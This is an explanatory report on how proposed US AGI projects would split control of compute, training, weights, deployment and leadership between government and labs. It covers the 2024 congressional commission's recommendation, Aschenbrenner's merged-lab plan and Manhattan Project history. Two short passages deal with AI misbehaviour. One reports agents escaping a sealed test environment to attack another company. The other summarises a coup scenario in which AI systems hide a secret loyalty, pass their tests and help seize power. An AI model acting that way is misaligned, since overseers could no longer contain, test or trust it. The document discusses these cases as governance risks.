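# How proposed US AGI projects divide control between the government and AI labs

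## What it means to control an AGI project

An AGI project is an organized effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive domains. In the United States, a few private companies, known in the field as labs, do this work today. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, a congressional commission, researchers, companies and politicians have published designs for a larger, American-led effort. Some would put the federal government in charge of a single secure program, while others would leave nearly everything under private control, with government encouragement. Several use the name of the Manhattan Project, the Army program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

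The designs are hard to compare because "control" covers several things that different people can hold at once. To build a model, a lab needs compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power that train and run AI models. It then carries out a training run, the process that produces the model. Someone has to authorize the run, pay for it and be able to stop it. The run produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Deployment means putting the model to use. This includes a public launch, but also a lab using a new model to work on its own code or a spy agency running it on a closed network.

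Some writers go beyond AGI and discuss superintelligence, AI much more capable than any human, but the boundary between the two is unclear. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field, which is only slightly more than AGI usually means.

### The five control questions

Different people can control different parts of an AGI project, much as they can in a restaurant. One person might have the say over the kitchen, and others over lighting the stove, the recipe, the menu or the head chef.

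1. Who owns the compute? This is the kitchen. A chef who rents it can cook what he likes until the lease runs out, and a lab that rents its data centers from a cloud company has the same worry.
2. Who starts and stops training? Somebody lights the stove, and somebody (perhaps not the same person) can order a pot off the heat when it smells wrong. Stopping is the harder right to exercise, since by then the restaurant has bought the ingredients and the guests are waiting.
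3. Who holds the weights? The weights are the recipe. A landlord can lock the kitchen, but a cook who leaves with a copy can make the dish wherever there is a stove. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that companies have a commercial reason to make their models widely available. Selling access over the internet keeps the weights at home, though; publishing them does not.
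4. Who decides on deployment? The chef puts a dish on the menu, and a health inspector can take it off. Something like the second half happened in June 2026. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of the US government, with no technical or business reason behind it. A lab can hold the weights and still not have the last word on their use.
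5. Who appoints and removes the leaders? An owner who never enters the kitchen can fire the chef, and a chef who knows this will cook with the owner's tastes in mind. An answer here can therefore change the answers to everything above it.

### The right to decide, and who really decides

A contract or statute may answer all five questions and still poorly describe what happens in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their company example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. They also give the example of a country's president, who really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

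The gap between formal and real authority exists mostly because subordinates know more than their bosses. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same things, overruling him without that knowledge will probably lead to a worse result, so the boss approves. Similarly, a patient who signs a consent form for surgery has every right to refuse, but the surgeon has chosen the operation. According to Aghion and Tirole, subordinates gain more real authority when the boss has too many matters to look into, when a decision is due too soon, or when several superiors must agree before any of them can step in.

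All of those conditions seem likely in an AGI project. An official with the legal power to halt a training run would probably rely on the lab's own engineers to learn whether there was a reason to halt it. Giving the official more formal power might not fix this. Aghion and Tirole argue that subordinates who expect the boss to overrule them put less effort into gathering information, and may also share less of it if their aims differ enough from the boss's.

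Hart (2017) also points out in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that real contracts leave out important things. He calls the right to decide those things the residual control right. He argues that it belongs to the owner of the asset, and he takes this right to be what ownership is.

His example is a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter because high-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to dig but more expensive for the plant to burn. The contract does not mention ash and the plant has no good alternative nearby, so the mine's owner may deliver high-ash coal or demand a high price for switching. If the plant had bought the mine beforehand, it could order the low-ash coal and fire a manager who refused.

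A government agency could be in the same position as the power plant. It might pay a lab for a model that translates intercepted messages, then find two years later that the model is very good at breaking into computer networks. The agency would like every other copy locked away. If the contract doesn't cover other copies, that decision belongs to the owner of the weights, which under an ordinary service contract is the lab.

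Nationalizing a lab, which means the government takes ownership of the company or its assets, may not give the government control over it. Hart points out that buying a mine would not be worth much if its manager were indispensable, because she could demand a huge raise for following the owner's orders. The purchase works only if someone else could run the mine. How much control nationalization would give the government therefore depends on whether anyone else could run a frontier lab, which is an empirical question. A contract can transfer the lab's data centers and weights to the government, but its researchers could still resign.

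### What the Defense Production Act lets a president order

Unlike a power plant, a government can change the law when it dislikes a gap in a contract. Congress did this for some purposes in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, when it passed the Defense Production Act (DPA). Plans for AGI projects often refer to it. In *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a guide for members of Congress, Neenan and Nicastro (2023) describe two powers in the Act's first title.

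The better-known power lets the president require a company to accept an order he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense, and to fill it before its other orders. Suppose a chipmaker has promised this month's output to an online retailer. One of three cabinet members (defense, energy or homeland security) first determines in writing that a program promotes national defense. An agency working on that program then orders the same chips with a "DO" rating. Apart from narrow exceptions in the regulations, the chipmaker has to accept the order and fill it before the retailer's. A later order with a "DX" rating would go ahead of both. The government still pays for its chips, and the law shields the chipmaker from liability for complying. Officials can also give priority to a contract between two private firms when a defense order depends on it, so a prime contractor's rating can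 extend down its supply chain.

The Pentagon puts DO ratings on the vast majority of its contracts, while the secretary of defense gives the DX rating to very few programs, according to a supplier guide distributed by NDIA, the defense industry's association. The priority power also extends beyond weapons. Neenan and Nicastro cite a count of at least 73 uses of the act's first title against COVID-19 between March 2020 and September 2021. According to GAO's *Defense Production Act*, agencies place their ratings through six separate systems, each under a department that knows the goods in question.

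Allocation is the broader power, letting the president direct the general distribution of materials, services and facilities, as the government did with scarce metals during the Second World War. Neenan and Nicastro report that no president has taken an allocation action since the end of the Cold War. On a plain reading, "facilities" might include data centers, though lawyers dispute whether the act permits a takeover of AI development itself.

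The DPA's priority power excludes contracts of employment, so a president cannot use it to assign researchers to a project. The original law also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that title of the act lapse in 1953. The act contains no procedure for replacing a chief executive. Of the five questions, the DPA therefore bears mainly on compute, and more on who gets it first than on who owns it.

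Two other parts of the act use incentives. Under one, officials can offer loans and purchase commitments to expand production, and can install equipment in private plants. Under the other, they can sponsor voluntary agreements that let competing firms plan together with some protection from antitrust law. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes how the Trump administration invoked that provision to ease munitions shortages during the war with Iran.

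Most of the DPA also expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions lapsed in October 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records a November extension to January 30, 2026. A December law then extended them to September 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The government will need another vote to keep its priority and allocation powers over companies after that, but its power to bring companies together under voluntary agreements is permanent.

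### Who controlled the Manhattan Project

Another way to divide control is the government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, which the Manhattan Project did much to create. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a university or company employs the staff and runs the work under contract. Sixteen of the Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories work this way. The government sets the mission and pays for the work, and it can give the contract to someone else if it is unhappy. In 2006, the contract for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, passed from the University of California alone to a consortium that included the university. The buildings and most of the scientists stayed, which makes the change a close real-world parallel to replacing the manager of Hart's coal mine.

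The Manhattan Project began with research that President Roosevelt organized after a letter from Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard in 1939, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. The Army took over in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves of the Corps of Engineers in charge that September. Groves answered to a small military policy committee and, above it, to the secretary of war and the president. Spending on the project was about 0.4 percent of US GDP in its peak year.

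The government owned the Manhattan Project's reactors, separation plants and laboratories, which were its counterpart to compute. The Army also built and guarded the towns around them. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the Army's role as creating and securing the space in which the scientists could work. Within days of his appointment, Groves obtained the right to use the War Production Board's top priority rating for supplies, AAA, a forerunner of the DX rating. By his own account, he drafted the letter granting it, and the head of the board signed only after Groves threatened to go to the president.

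Contractors did the research and production, and their real authority varied a great deal. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos from 1943. It handled the laboratory's payroll and purchasing, though its officials did not at first know what the laboratory was for. Groves, not the university, picked J. Robert Oppenheimer as scientific director, and Oppenheimer and his physicists settled the technical questions. The university was legally the operator, but it seems to have made few important decisions.

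By contrast, the chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. It took its costs plus a fee of one dollar, gave up the patents, and wanted to leave once the war was over (General Electric replaced it in 1946). The physicists in Chicago who had conceived the reactor wanted about 1,500 channels for uranium fuel, but DuPont's engineers built 2,004 to allow a margin for error. The first full-scale reactor shut itself down soon after it started in September 1944, because xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. Fuel in the spare channels overcame the effect. The Army could have overruled DuPont's design but luckily let it stand, much as Aghion and Tirole would predict of a boss facing a better-informed subordinate.

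The government kept what the Manhattan Project's contractors produced. DuPont handed its plutonium to the Army, and the finished bombs stayed in government custody. CAFE, a legal commentary site, contrasts today's public-private ventures with the Manhattan Project, which built a bomb that the government owned. The closest thing the project had to model weights was the bomb's design, which was much harder to guard than the metal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949.

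The government kept the decision to use the bomb. In June 1945, a committee under Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, recommended using it against Japan. Several of the project's leading scientists sat on a panel that advised this committee, but neither DuPont nor the University of California had a vote. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition, drafted by Szilard, that asked President Truman to make the decision personally and not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. The petition did not reach him before the bombing.

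How much Truman himself decided about using the atomic bomb is less clear than the usual account suggests. Groves drafted the order of July 25, 1945, and the Army's acting chief of staff signed it. Under the order, the air force was to drop the first bomb as soon as weather permitted after about August 3, and further bombs as they became ready. The bombing of Nagasaki on August 9 therefore needed no new approval from the president. Groves later described Truman's decision as one of noninterference. Truman's actual control did not match his formal authority until August 10, when he prohibited any further use without his express permission. So even in the project that the AGI proposals use as their model of state control, the president spent some of the crucial weeks approving a plan that his subordinates had made.

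### Where the comparison with the bomb breaks down

War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in September 2026, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Such analogies are common. The article quotes Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. It still finds the comparison useful as a warning against leaving an enormous decision to one person. Just as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, the head of a lab can, more or less alone, release a model that could harm millions of people once others misuse it.

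According to the article, the two cases differ in the checks on that person. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, the cabinet can invoke the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. Lab executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. The point about the mandate seems right, but the article seems to overstate the checks slightly, since impeachment takes weeks and a launch takes minutes. The comparison also overlooks that a lab's decision can be easier to reverse. A launched missile can't be recalled, but a lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as happened for those 18 days in June. The lab loses that option once someone has published or stolen the weights.

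The War on the Rocks article's other complaint is about surety, the Pentagon's term for assurance that weapons are safe, secure and under positive control. Nuclear states guard their warheads with soldiers, whereas AI companies make money by spreading their product widely and fast. The companies sometimes fail to contain it even in testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The article expresses doubt that nuclear-style surety is possible for models already so widespread. It calls for stricter test environments and, where necessary, delays to public deployment.

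For the question of control, the biggest difference between the Manhattan Project and an AGI project is who had the technology at the start. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are all in the private sector. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* treats this as the most crucial fact about the two efforts, since the government started the atomic project, oversaw all of it, and controlled the technology afterwards. Daalder, in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, objects that no private company may build, own or sell a nuclear weapon, yet companies building AI that their own leaders call comparably dangerous face almost no regulation.

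Mint also claims that the government of the 1940s understood the exact nature of the science. This is true only if "the government" includes the scientists it was paying. Groves was an engineer and relied on physicists throughout, but his position let him choose them, house them in Army-owned buildings and read their reports. In Hart's terms, the government held the residual rights from the first day because it had paid for the assets, and its contractors got only the rights it signed over to them.

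AI labs already hold the weights and employ the researchers, and they either own their compute or rent it from other companies. A government that wants any of this has to buy it, bargain for it or find a law that compels its transfer. DuPont took one dollar and was glad to leave, but the labs will probably ask for more because they are competing for a market that by one estimate, which Poneman cites with some disbelief, is worth $14 quadrillion.

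## The 2024 congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

The most prominent official call for an American AGI project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Party leaders in the House and Senate choose the commission's 12 members, who study how economic ties with China affect national security and send Congress a report every year. The commission can only advise. In an interview published as *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Mike Kuiken says that a Republican and a Democrat co-chair each hearing.

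USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the members chose as the most important. The first is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 members voted to approve the whole report that November, but it also covers topics such as unsafe consumer goods and the Middle East, so the vote does not show how strongly each member supported this recommendation.

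### What the commission asked for

The recommendation is only about 130 words long, and much of its meaning depends on the phrase "Manhattan Project-like," which the commissioners did not explain. The original project was fast, expensive and secret, and the government owned nearly everything in it. A new program could be as fast and expensive without the same degree of government ownership.

The commissioners listed two actions for Congress as examples of what the program would need. One is to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". Congress usually provides money one year at a time, which makes it hard for an agency to make commitments to a company for later years. A cloud company that needs three years to build a data center wants to know that it will still have a customer when it finishes.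 With multiyear authority, an agency can sign a contract for the whole period, and the company can rely on that contract to borrow and build. The commissioners did not name the agency or say how much money Congress should provide.

The other action is for Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a DX rating, the top priority mark for defense orders, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". This category is much broader than the few programs that normally get the rating, and might include chips, transformers, gas turbines and cooling pumps. If every buyer of those items could claim top priority, the rating would not put any of them ahead of the others. It is also unclear whether a lab could use the rating for data centers that mostly serve its paying customers.

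The USCC's definition of AGI sets two different standards. The USCC describes AGI as "as good as or better than" human capabilities in all cognitive domains, but also says it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched human capabilities would meet the first standard but not the second. If a contract paid a lab for reaching AGI, the two sides could therefore disagree about whether the lab had done so.

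### What it implies about control

The recommendation bears most directly on compute among the five control questions, but it settles only who pays and who gets supplies first. The money would go to companies that already own data centers, so those companies would probably keep owning them. The commissioners named no one who could authorize or stop a training run. They gave the secretary of defense a role in supply but none in deployment.

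The commission's closest reference to control of the model weights is the word "acquiring". A government agency can acquire a capability by taking a copy of the weights or by paying for access to a model that stays on the lab's servers. If the agency only paid for access, the lab could change the model or end the service, subject to the contract.

The commissioners also did not say who would lead the project, although they were specific about other bodies. In the same list, USCC asked for a task force on export controls that would report to the national security advisor and have its own budget and staff. A year later, USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) called for a drone factory that the government would own and a contractor would operate. Perhaps the commissioners could not agree on who should run an AGI project, or thought that Congress should decide.

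Contracting suggests that the labs would keep day-to-day control, since a company under contract normally hires its own staff and runs its own machines. The commissioners also wrote of companies in the plural, which sounds more like several separate efforts than one merged laboratory. In the press, Snider (2024) read the proposal the same way in *The New Cold War*, calling it a public-private partnership, a phrase that does not appear in the recommendation.

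This is only an inference, however. The Army also ran the Manhattan Project through contracts, but it owned the plants and the bombs. A contract can give the government almost any degree of control, depending on its terms, and the commission did not propose any terms.

The government also has less bargaining power than it did in the 1940s. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026), one of the commission's policy analysts, puts the 2025 capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google on AI at $350 billion or more. That is more than 1 percent of US GDP, over twice the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. DuPont would not have built a plutonium reactor without the Army's money, but the labs and their cloud providers are building AI infrastructure without a federal contract. Such a contract would therefore give the government less control than it did then, unless it came with something the companies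 cannot get elsewhere, such as priority for scarce equipment.

### The evidence that China was racing

A race to AGI would require China to be trying to build it, but the report's chapter on emerging technologies makes a more general case. USCC argued that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favor, and that China was advancing rapidly in AI, including for military uses. But the chapter also describes China's record as one of "mixed success". It lists the United States as ahead in AI models, total compute and cloud services, and the United States and like-minded countries as ahead in advanced chips.

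Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about AI, went through the 793-page report the day it came out and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the US race to build it. He also looked at the 2017 AI plan from China's State Council, the usual source for the claim that China means to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan's target was a domestic AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which Lovely considered an ordinary industrial ambition. He compared the commission's claims to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, although it had four and the United States had dozens.

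Lovely also listed factual errors in the report, which refers to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed and describes OpenAI as a closed model when it is a company. These errors are embarrassing in a document that calls for a wartime effort, but the missing evidence is a more serious complaint because the errors have little bearing on whether the effort is a good idea.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the proposal to Reuters. He said that China was racing toward AGI, and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. The second claim is plausible and does not depend on the first. If AGI is as powerful as the commissioners supposed, the United States might want it early whatever China is doing. But that is an argument for speed, and it does not obviously justify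 a national project when private labs are already moving fast.

Helberg may have had evidence he could not share. The commission receives classified briefings and puts some of what it learns into a classified annex. But most of what outside specialists have published since then suggests otherwise. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) contrasts Washington, where people sometimes talk of a race to AGI, with Beijing, where the discussion is about economic and industrial uses. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said flatly that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want to use AI to improve everything from factories to drug discovery.

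Part of the disagreement may come from translation. Luong explains that the Chinese term usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers in official documents to broadly capable AI, and does not imply that it matches the human mind. She describes China's strategy as a bet on widespread adoption and steady improvement rather than a single breakthrough model. She considers it an open question whether Beijing prefers this strategy or has settled for it because American export controls limit its supply of chips. If Beijing has settled for it, China's aims could change once it has the chips.

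### Would a national project provoke a race?

Some critics think the proposal could bring about the race it assumes. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a Manhattan Project for AI wrongly assumes rivals won't interfere. They expect China to do so rather than accept either lasting American dominance or the risk that the Americans lose control of what they build. China might begin by spying on the project, then sabotage training runs through cyberattacks, and in the extreme case physically attack the data centers, which are large, hot and hard to hide. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it deters any state from trying to seize dominance.

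In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman similarly argue that the premises offered in favor of racing are better reasons to avoid it. Those premises are that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, the state in second place has a strong reason to attack before it loses, and the state in first place has a strong reason to skimp on safety to stay ahead. Even if a state won without a war or a safety failure, whoever controlled the winning system would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home.

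Katzke and Futerman also dispute the idea that states have no choice but to race. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it is confident that the other is doing the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Even in a trust dilemma, either side may still race if it sees signs that the other is racing.

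The natural reply is that China may race anyway, and the United States would then have given up its lead for nothing. Mahmood (2026), who works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, argues in testimony to the same House committee that China intends to overtake the United States by 2030. He adds that China lacks the capital, talent and chips to do so fairly, and therefore relies increasingly on stealing American AI.

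The risk of theft by China seems to be a weaker argument for a national project than it first appears. If China mostly follows by copying, a faster American project would give it better things to copy, unless the project were also much more secure than the labs are now. The Soviet Union got the design of the atomic bomb from inside the Manhattan Project's guarded Army laboratory. Neither of the two actions the commissioners listed concerns security.

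The reply is stronger against the hope for mutual restraint. A trust dilemma is encouraging only if each side can check on the other, and nobody has shown that the United States could reliably detect a secret Chinese training run. But this does not settle whether Washington should announce a Manhattan Project. Beijing can already see that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. It would learn more about how the US government plans to use the result if Washington announced a program to lead in AGI, with a Pentagon priority rating. China's apparent lack of interest in AGI through early 2026 is not evidence against the critics, since the United States never built the project they warned about.

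### What happened to the recommendation

In *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development*, published a week after the report, Valverde (2024) described Congress as considering the program. But the proposal came from an advisory commission and was not a bill, and Congress does not appear to have established or funded such a program since. The closest it has come is probably a provision in the December 2025 defense authorization act requiring the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. That committee makes policy for the department and does not build models.

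The next Congress seems unlikely to take up the idea soon. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations and oversight of technology companies. It is still unclear what else they will do about AI.

The commission's public 2025 recommendations do not include an AGI program. They do include an ambitious technological goal, "Quantum First" by 2030, with money for quantum computing and a new software institute. Others cover biotechnology and manufacturing, and one would let Chinese customers rent the most advanced American chips through the cloud but not buy them. The commission also put a recommendation on advanced technology competition in a classified annex, which could contain a version of the AGI proposal.

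USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on November 18, has a chapter on China's bid to control every layer of AI, "from wafer to weights". According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commission now wants independent security assessments before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models for certain sensitive purposes. It also wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales will not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. Like the DX rating, the second proposal aims to put American buyers first, but it does so by restricting exports. None of the AI measures that Radio Free Asia describes is a plan to build AGI.

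The commission seems to have dropped its top 2024 recommendation without publicly explaining why. Private money may have made the funding half of the proposal look unnecessary. A change in leadership doesn't fully explain the decision, because the chair and vice chair in 2026, Randall Schriver and Mike Kuiken, were both among the 12 who approved the original recommendation.

### The Warp Speed alternative

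Later advocates of a national push have sometimes asked instead for an "Operation Warp Speed" for AI, after the federal program that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production in 2020. The government backed several companies at once, ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and used priority ratings to get the manufacturers their supplies. Pfizer took no federal development money, but the government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators cleared the vaccine.

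The vaccine program is a closer match than the Manhattan Project for what the commission spelled out, which was contracts with leading companies and priority for their supplies. It would also answer some of the control questions fairly clearly. The vaccine makers kept their factories, and the government bought doses without taking over the companies. A similar AI project would have the government pay to use a model and leave the weights with the lab.

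Warp Speed had two things that the commission's proposal lacks. It had named leaders, with a former pharmaceutical executive in charge of the science and an Army general in charge of logistics. And the Food and Drug Administration had to authorize a vaccine before a company could put it on the market. No American agency has a comparable duty to approve AI models before release. Without one, a Warp Speed for AI would help the labs build faster and leave deployment decisions mostly to them.

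## Aschenbrenner's plan for merged labs under a government chain of command

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently worked at OpenAI, called for a similar project five months before the commission did. He published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays on the future of AI, in June 2024. Its fourth part, *The Project*, predicts that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028, because Washington will not let a start-up develop superintelligence on its own. Aschenbrenner describes this as mainly a forecast and says the project is coming whether anyone likes it or not. But he also argues at length that the government should be in charge, and that claim needs different evidence from the forecast.

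Aschenbrenner expects the change to resemble the spring of 2020, when American officials went from dismissing Covid to spending trillions of dollars on it within weeks. The trigger might be an AI system that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs. He writes that a few hundred researchers will have moved to a secure location by "late 26/27/28". The earliest of those dates has arrived without a merger, although he expected the government to act late and clumsily.

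### How the labs would merge

Aschenbrenner doubts that the military will put the researchers on its payroll, though he doesn't rule it out. He thinks a joint venture between the big cloud companies, the labs and the government is more likely, perhaps set up through defense contracts. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the labs would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his). He compares this to the commitments that labs made to the White House in 2023, which no law required. But a merger would end the labs' independence, while the 2023 commitments required little of them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers the blunter option of using the Defense Production Act.

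Aschenbrenner suggests that the project's relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. These companies own factories and hire their own engineers, but can't sell their most advanced weapons without the government's permission. Boeing developed the B-29 bomber during the Second World War and later used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner hopes that AI companies will similarly move from military work to civilian products.

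It is unclear how much control this would leave the companies. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview from the same month, Dwarkesh Patel said he would be very worried if the project were directly part of the military. Aschenbrenner asked whether Skunk Works, Lockheed's unit for secret aircraft, was part of the military, and added, "They call the shots," presumably referring to the Pentagon.

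The comparison also leaves out that Boeing and Lockheed Martin compete with each other. If one of them performs badly or asks too much, the Pentagon can give the next contract to the other. A merger of all the leading labs would leave the government with a single supplier. The government would then depend on that supplier as Hart's mine owner depends on an indispensable manager.

### What the plan settles about control

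Aschenbrenner is most specific about protecting the model weights. He wants intelligence agencies to help guard them, and he expects researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material and "reduced freedom to leave". He doesn't say which law would stop researchers from leaving, and the priority power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) excludes employment contracts.

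Guarding the weights would not necessarily mean owning them. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner calls his plan "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies are banned from possessing nuclear weapons. The footnote implies that the companies would hold the finished model in some form, perhaps jointly with the government, but he doesn't spell out the terms.

It is equally unclear who would own the compute. The government would pay for much of a "trillion-dollar cluster" of chips and provide physical security for the data centers. The cloud companies might still own the buildings, as they probably would under the commission's proposal, or the government might own them, as it owned Hanford.

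The government would keep the military uses of superintelligence for itself, and would first use it for defense, such as protecting critical infrastructure from hackers. Companies in the venture, and others, could sell civilian products once "the initial peril has passed". Aschenbrenner doesn't say who would decide when that is, but whoever does could keep the companies out of a very large market until then.

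He says even less about who would start and stop training. He mentions a possible three-month delay to a training run as the kind of decision that needs a serious chain of command, but he doesn't say who would head it and refers to the leaders only as "whoever they put in charge". In another footnote, he recalls that Congress and the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project (a few congressional leaders did, because they had to get its funding approved) and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

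Aschenbrenner gives a strong reason for having a chain of command but barely describes one, and he acknowledges this gap. He asks how the checks and balances would work and what a sane chain of command would look like, and says these questions have received "scarcely any attention."

Aschenbrenner does propose one check from outside the country, an alliance of democracies modeled on the 1943 Quebec Agreement. In that agreement, Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it against third parties without each other's consent. The alliance would include Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, and allies such as Japan and South Korea. An ally's veto could matter on paper, but Britain consented to the bomb's use in July 1945 after playing little part in the decision.

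### The case against command by a chief executive

Aschenbrenner argues for state command because he expects superintelligence to be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon. Democracies have already decided that elected governments should control the military, and he thinks it would be radical to make an exception for a company. A chief executive with a large enough lead might be able to overthrow the government, possibly without employees' help, because AI systems would be doing most of their work by then. Ordinary employees could also misuse the system unnoticed because labs' internal controls are so weak.

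He argues that the US military could have seized power at any time, but courts, laws and officers' refusal to follow illegal orders have held it back for more than two centuries. The labs' special governance structures, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He probably means November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired chief executive Sam Altman and took him back within days.

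Patel replies that American institutions have almost broken several times, and that a president could use superintelligence to seize power just as a chief executive could. He would prefer that several companies keep building AI, with the government helping to protect them and each company consulting the national security advisor before its next big training run. He also thinks nationalization would be hard to reverse, so the country should wait until it knows how fast AI is advancing. Aschenbrenner answers that he doesn't expect nationalization while the situation is unclear, and admits to "very mixed feelings" about a government project.

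The US government's two-century track record is good evidence about how it behaves when it depends on human cooperation, but much weaker evidence about how it would behave if it didn't. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need other people to fight for them and run their offices. Advanced AI could remove that need. A general can refuse an illegal order today, but a president with robot soldiers that obey only him would not need the general's cooperation.

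Aschenbrenner proposes programming AI systems to follow the Constitution, as officers must. Davidson and colleagues recommend something similar, but they worry about how anyone would check that the systems comply. Someone who controls an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they behave well in tests while serving one person. Those systems could then pass the loyalty on to the systems they design.

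In one of their scenarios, the US government merges AI development into a single project in 2030 and appoints Dr. Nathan Reeves to lead it. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems loyal only to him, and has them hide the same loyalty in every later model, including the ones the military buys. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House. The government had formal authority over Reeves until then, but nobody outside the project understood its systems well enough to catch him.

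The scenario is fictional, and a chief executive could do much the same. Davidson and colleagues agree with Aschenbrenner about that danger. They say it may be easy for the head of a private company to demand AI systems loyal to him personally, and that the biggest risks come from heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

Who should command superintelligence is a separate question from how many projects there should be. A government could hold a veto over training at three separate labs, and a single company could outgrow all its rivals without any government plan. Aschenbrenner gives good reasons for putting the labs under public authority, but merging them needs a further argument.

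### One project or several

Aschenbrenner's argument for merging the labs is mostly about security and speed. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. He thinks security alone is almost enough to justify a single project, because China would otherwise steal the weights. A merger would also stop American labs from cutting corners to beat each other, and it would pool their chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that pooling chips would bring larger training runs forward by about a year, even without other substantial help.

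Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, questions each of these benefits. A national project might provoke China, as critics of the commission's proposal also warned. China might respond with heavier attacks and a merger of its own, so neither security nor the American lead would necessarily improve. The government could also protect several labs. Pooled chips would help, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the project down. Competing labs can push each other toward safety, for example by looking for faults in each other's models. If Washington had justified the project as a race with China, pausing it might be politically hard, even with a comfortable lead.

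Forethought mainly worries that a merged project would concentrate power. With no rivals, the project would have less commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing. The project would also be closer to the government than any one of several labs, partly because several labs would have to share the president's attention. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but it stresses that this is very uncertain. Davidson and Hadshar wrote both this note and much of the report on coups, so the two works don't provide independent support.

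Aschenbrenner doesn't think rival labs would be much of a check. He told Patel that nobody controls nuclear weapons by giving each state its own arsenal. If two or three companies were close to superintelligence, he thinks they would race to arm themselves, and poor security would soon give China, Russia and North Korea the same technology.

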